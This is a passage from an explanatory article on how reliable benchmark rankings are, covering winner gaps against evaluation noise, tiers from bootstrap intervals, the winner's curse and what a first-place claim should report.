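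Similar doubts arose earlier in medical imaging. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, examined eight Kaggle competitions, five on diagnosis and three on outlining structures in images. They compared two quantities:

- The winner gap is the difference between the best algorithm and the one at the edge of the top 10%.
- The evaluation noise is the spread of the differences between algorithms' public and private scores.

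In five competitions, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia and prostate cancer, the noise was larger than the winner gap. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, private scores were lower than public ones by more than the winner gap. The winner gap exceeded the noise only in the competitions on COVID-19 and on outlining nerves. Varoquaux and Cheplygina conclude that the other six had reached diminishing returns.

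This comparison probably makes the winners look less secure than they were. The difference between public and private scores includes noise from two test sets, while algorithms scored on the same private set share much of their noise, so a lead smaller than the evaluation noise can still be real. The result is stronger evidence that participants couldn't predict the winner from their public scores than that the winners' leads were due to chance.

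The same paper gives an example of progress that doesn't depend on any ranking, drawn from 478 studies on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain images. Studies with more participants tended to report lower accuracy, so a list of the highest published scores would have favoured small studies. But among studies with large samples, later ones did better than earlier ones. Varoquaux and Cheplygina also suggest borrowing superiority tests from clinical trials, which require an improvement to exceed a minimum useful size, not just zero.

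### When the ranking is still useful

A leaderboard can still be useful when agreement at the top is low, because the broad order often holds. In the depression audit, the two rankings agreed on about three-quarters of all pairs. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a benchmark of 39 language models for German public administration. They tested 15 of the models on summaries of European Union laws with three prompts. The average Kendall coefficient between the resulting rankings was 0.68, and some models moved by as many as seven places, but the best and worst groups remained separate.

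Some tests do identify a leader. A large test helps, but the size of the lead also matters. The top model on the pooled LiveBench tasks came first in 99.0% of Xu and colleagues' draws, even though there were only 318 tasks. WildBench has three times as many, but two models share its leading tier.

Someone who only wants a good model loses little by choosing the worse of two nearly equal ones, as the expected-regret calculation showed. However, models that a test can't separate may still differ in quality. *WorldJen* (2026) ranks six AI video generators on 50 prompts. The top two, Veo 3.1 Fast and Kling v2.6 Pro, are 24 rating points apart, and each rating is uncertain by about 65 points either way. *WorldJen* interprets this as a genuine near-tie in quality, but the data are also compatible with a gap several times as large as the observed one.

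Contests often have to name a winner anyway. Pavão describes a Kaggle contest on detecting wheat in images in which the top three shared $15,000 and the fourth missed out by a score of 0.0001. Contest rules often state that chance plays no role, partly because many countries regulate gambling. Organisers can still give the prize to the highest scorer if they state that rule in advance, but the prize isn't evidence that the winner has the best method.

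A tie-break can also reward something useful. The organisers of the NIPS Feature Selection Challenge compared each pair of entries with McNemar's test and treated insignificant differences as ties. They then preferred the entry that used fewer input variables. If two entries were still tied, they preferred the one that had selected fewer of the meaningless variables they had planted in the data.

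Pavão adds that a contest with more entrants is more likely to pick the wrong winner. He suggests that only entrants who beat the organisers' baseline in the development phase should advance to the final.

### Tiers instead of ranks

Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading most of their results as tiers. They computed a 95% bootstrap interval for each model's score, and their top tier includes every model whose interval overlaps the leader's.

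| Task | Neighbouring models with separate intervals | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 18.4% | 1 |
| Answering questions | 5.3% | 16 |
| Extracting topics | 2.6% | 7 |
| All three combined | 15.8% | 10 |

Mistral Large 3 is a clear winner at summarising. For answering questions, a public authority can choose among 16 models by other criteria, such as energy use or how much the developer discloses, without a measurable loss of quality.

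These tiers are probably wider than necessary. The intervals of two equally noisy, independent scores stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 3.9 standard errors of a single score. A direct test of the difference requires a gap of only 2.8 standard errors, and less if the models are tested on the same cases. However, picking the leader out of 39 models justifies some extra caution.

The tiers also depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. MÖVE gives each dataset equal weight, although one has 40 cases and some public ones have more than 800. Weighting the datasets by size would shrink the top tier from 16 models to 4 for question answering and from 7 to 1 for topic extraction. Dalerci and colleagues kept equal weights because their own small datasets are closer to the work of German authorities.

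The highest-ranked model below a tier boundary may be indistinguishable from the lowest-ranked model above it, as with any cut-off.

### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by cross-validation, then test once | Winner's curse in the test score | A poor choice if cross-validation is noisy or the population shifts | Nobody learns which model would have scored highest |
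| Tiers | Overinterpretation of small gaps | Real differences within a tier | No single winner |
| Published results for each case | Missing information about paired differences | Noise from training | Risk of revealing labels |
| Several splits | Dependence on one split and one training run | Dependence on the same participants | Many more training runs |
| Larger test | Noise from the test cases | Noise from training, shift | Collecting and labelling cases |
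| External data | Dependence on one population | Noise, if the new dataset is small | Access and comparable labels |

Authors who choose a configuration by cross-validation should report its test score, because the winner's curse also inflates the best cross-validation score. Under the assumptions used earlier, that score would be about 4 points too high with 96 equally good configurations and 219 development participants. A compromise is to test only a shortlist. Testing five configurations instead of 96 reduces the winner's curse on the 56-person test from 8 points to under 4.

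Publishing results for each case takes little effort. For the audit, this would be a table of 96 columns and 56 rows, from which readers could compute paired tests, rank intervals and tiers. Xu and colleagues audited all 14 benchmarks from such tables without running any models. If later researchers can work out the labels from the published file, they can tune their models to the test, so organisers may want to remove the case identifiers.

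When new data are unavailable, the best way to support a claim about methods is to draw several splits. Measurements of sample gain show that this can help as much as having several times as many test cases. But scores from new splits aren't comparable with scores already published for the official split.

Halving the winner's curse takes about four times as many test cases. For a mix of models like that on SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that limiting it to 1 point takes about 630 tasks, half a point about 2,500 and a tenth of a point about 63,000. In Pavão's experiments with data from the AutoDL contest, rankings were unstable below 1,000 test cases and nearly stable at around 10,000 on most datasets. Varoquaux and Cheplygina ask for at least several hundred cases in medical imaging. A larger hidden test also limits overfitting, which was rarely serious in the big Kaggle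 competitions.

External data are the only remedy in the table that can show whether a result holds for a different population, but they are often scarce. Sadeghi and colleagues tested E-DAIC-trained models on participants in a German clinical trial, but each test set for a single condition had at most 13 people. An accuracy of 75% on 13 people has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

### What to report with a first place

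A paper that claims first place should state:

1. whether the claim is about a trained model or a method, and for which population;
2. how many configurations the authors scored on the official test, and how they chose the one they report;
3. the number of independent test cases, and how many belong to the rarest class;
4. the lead over the runner-up with a paired interval, and the smallest lead that would matter in practice;
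5. which other models could be the true best, with the method and confidence level used;
6. the winner's rank in cross-validation, the test rank of the cross-validation winner, and the agreement between the two rankings both overall and among the leaders;
7. the winner's score on fresh cases or, failing that, an estimate of the winner's curse;
8. how much the results vary across seeds and splits, and how much tuning each rival method received;
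9. where readers can find the results for each test case.
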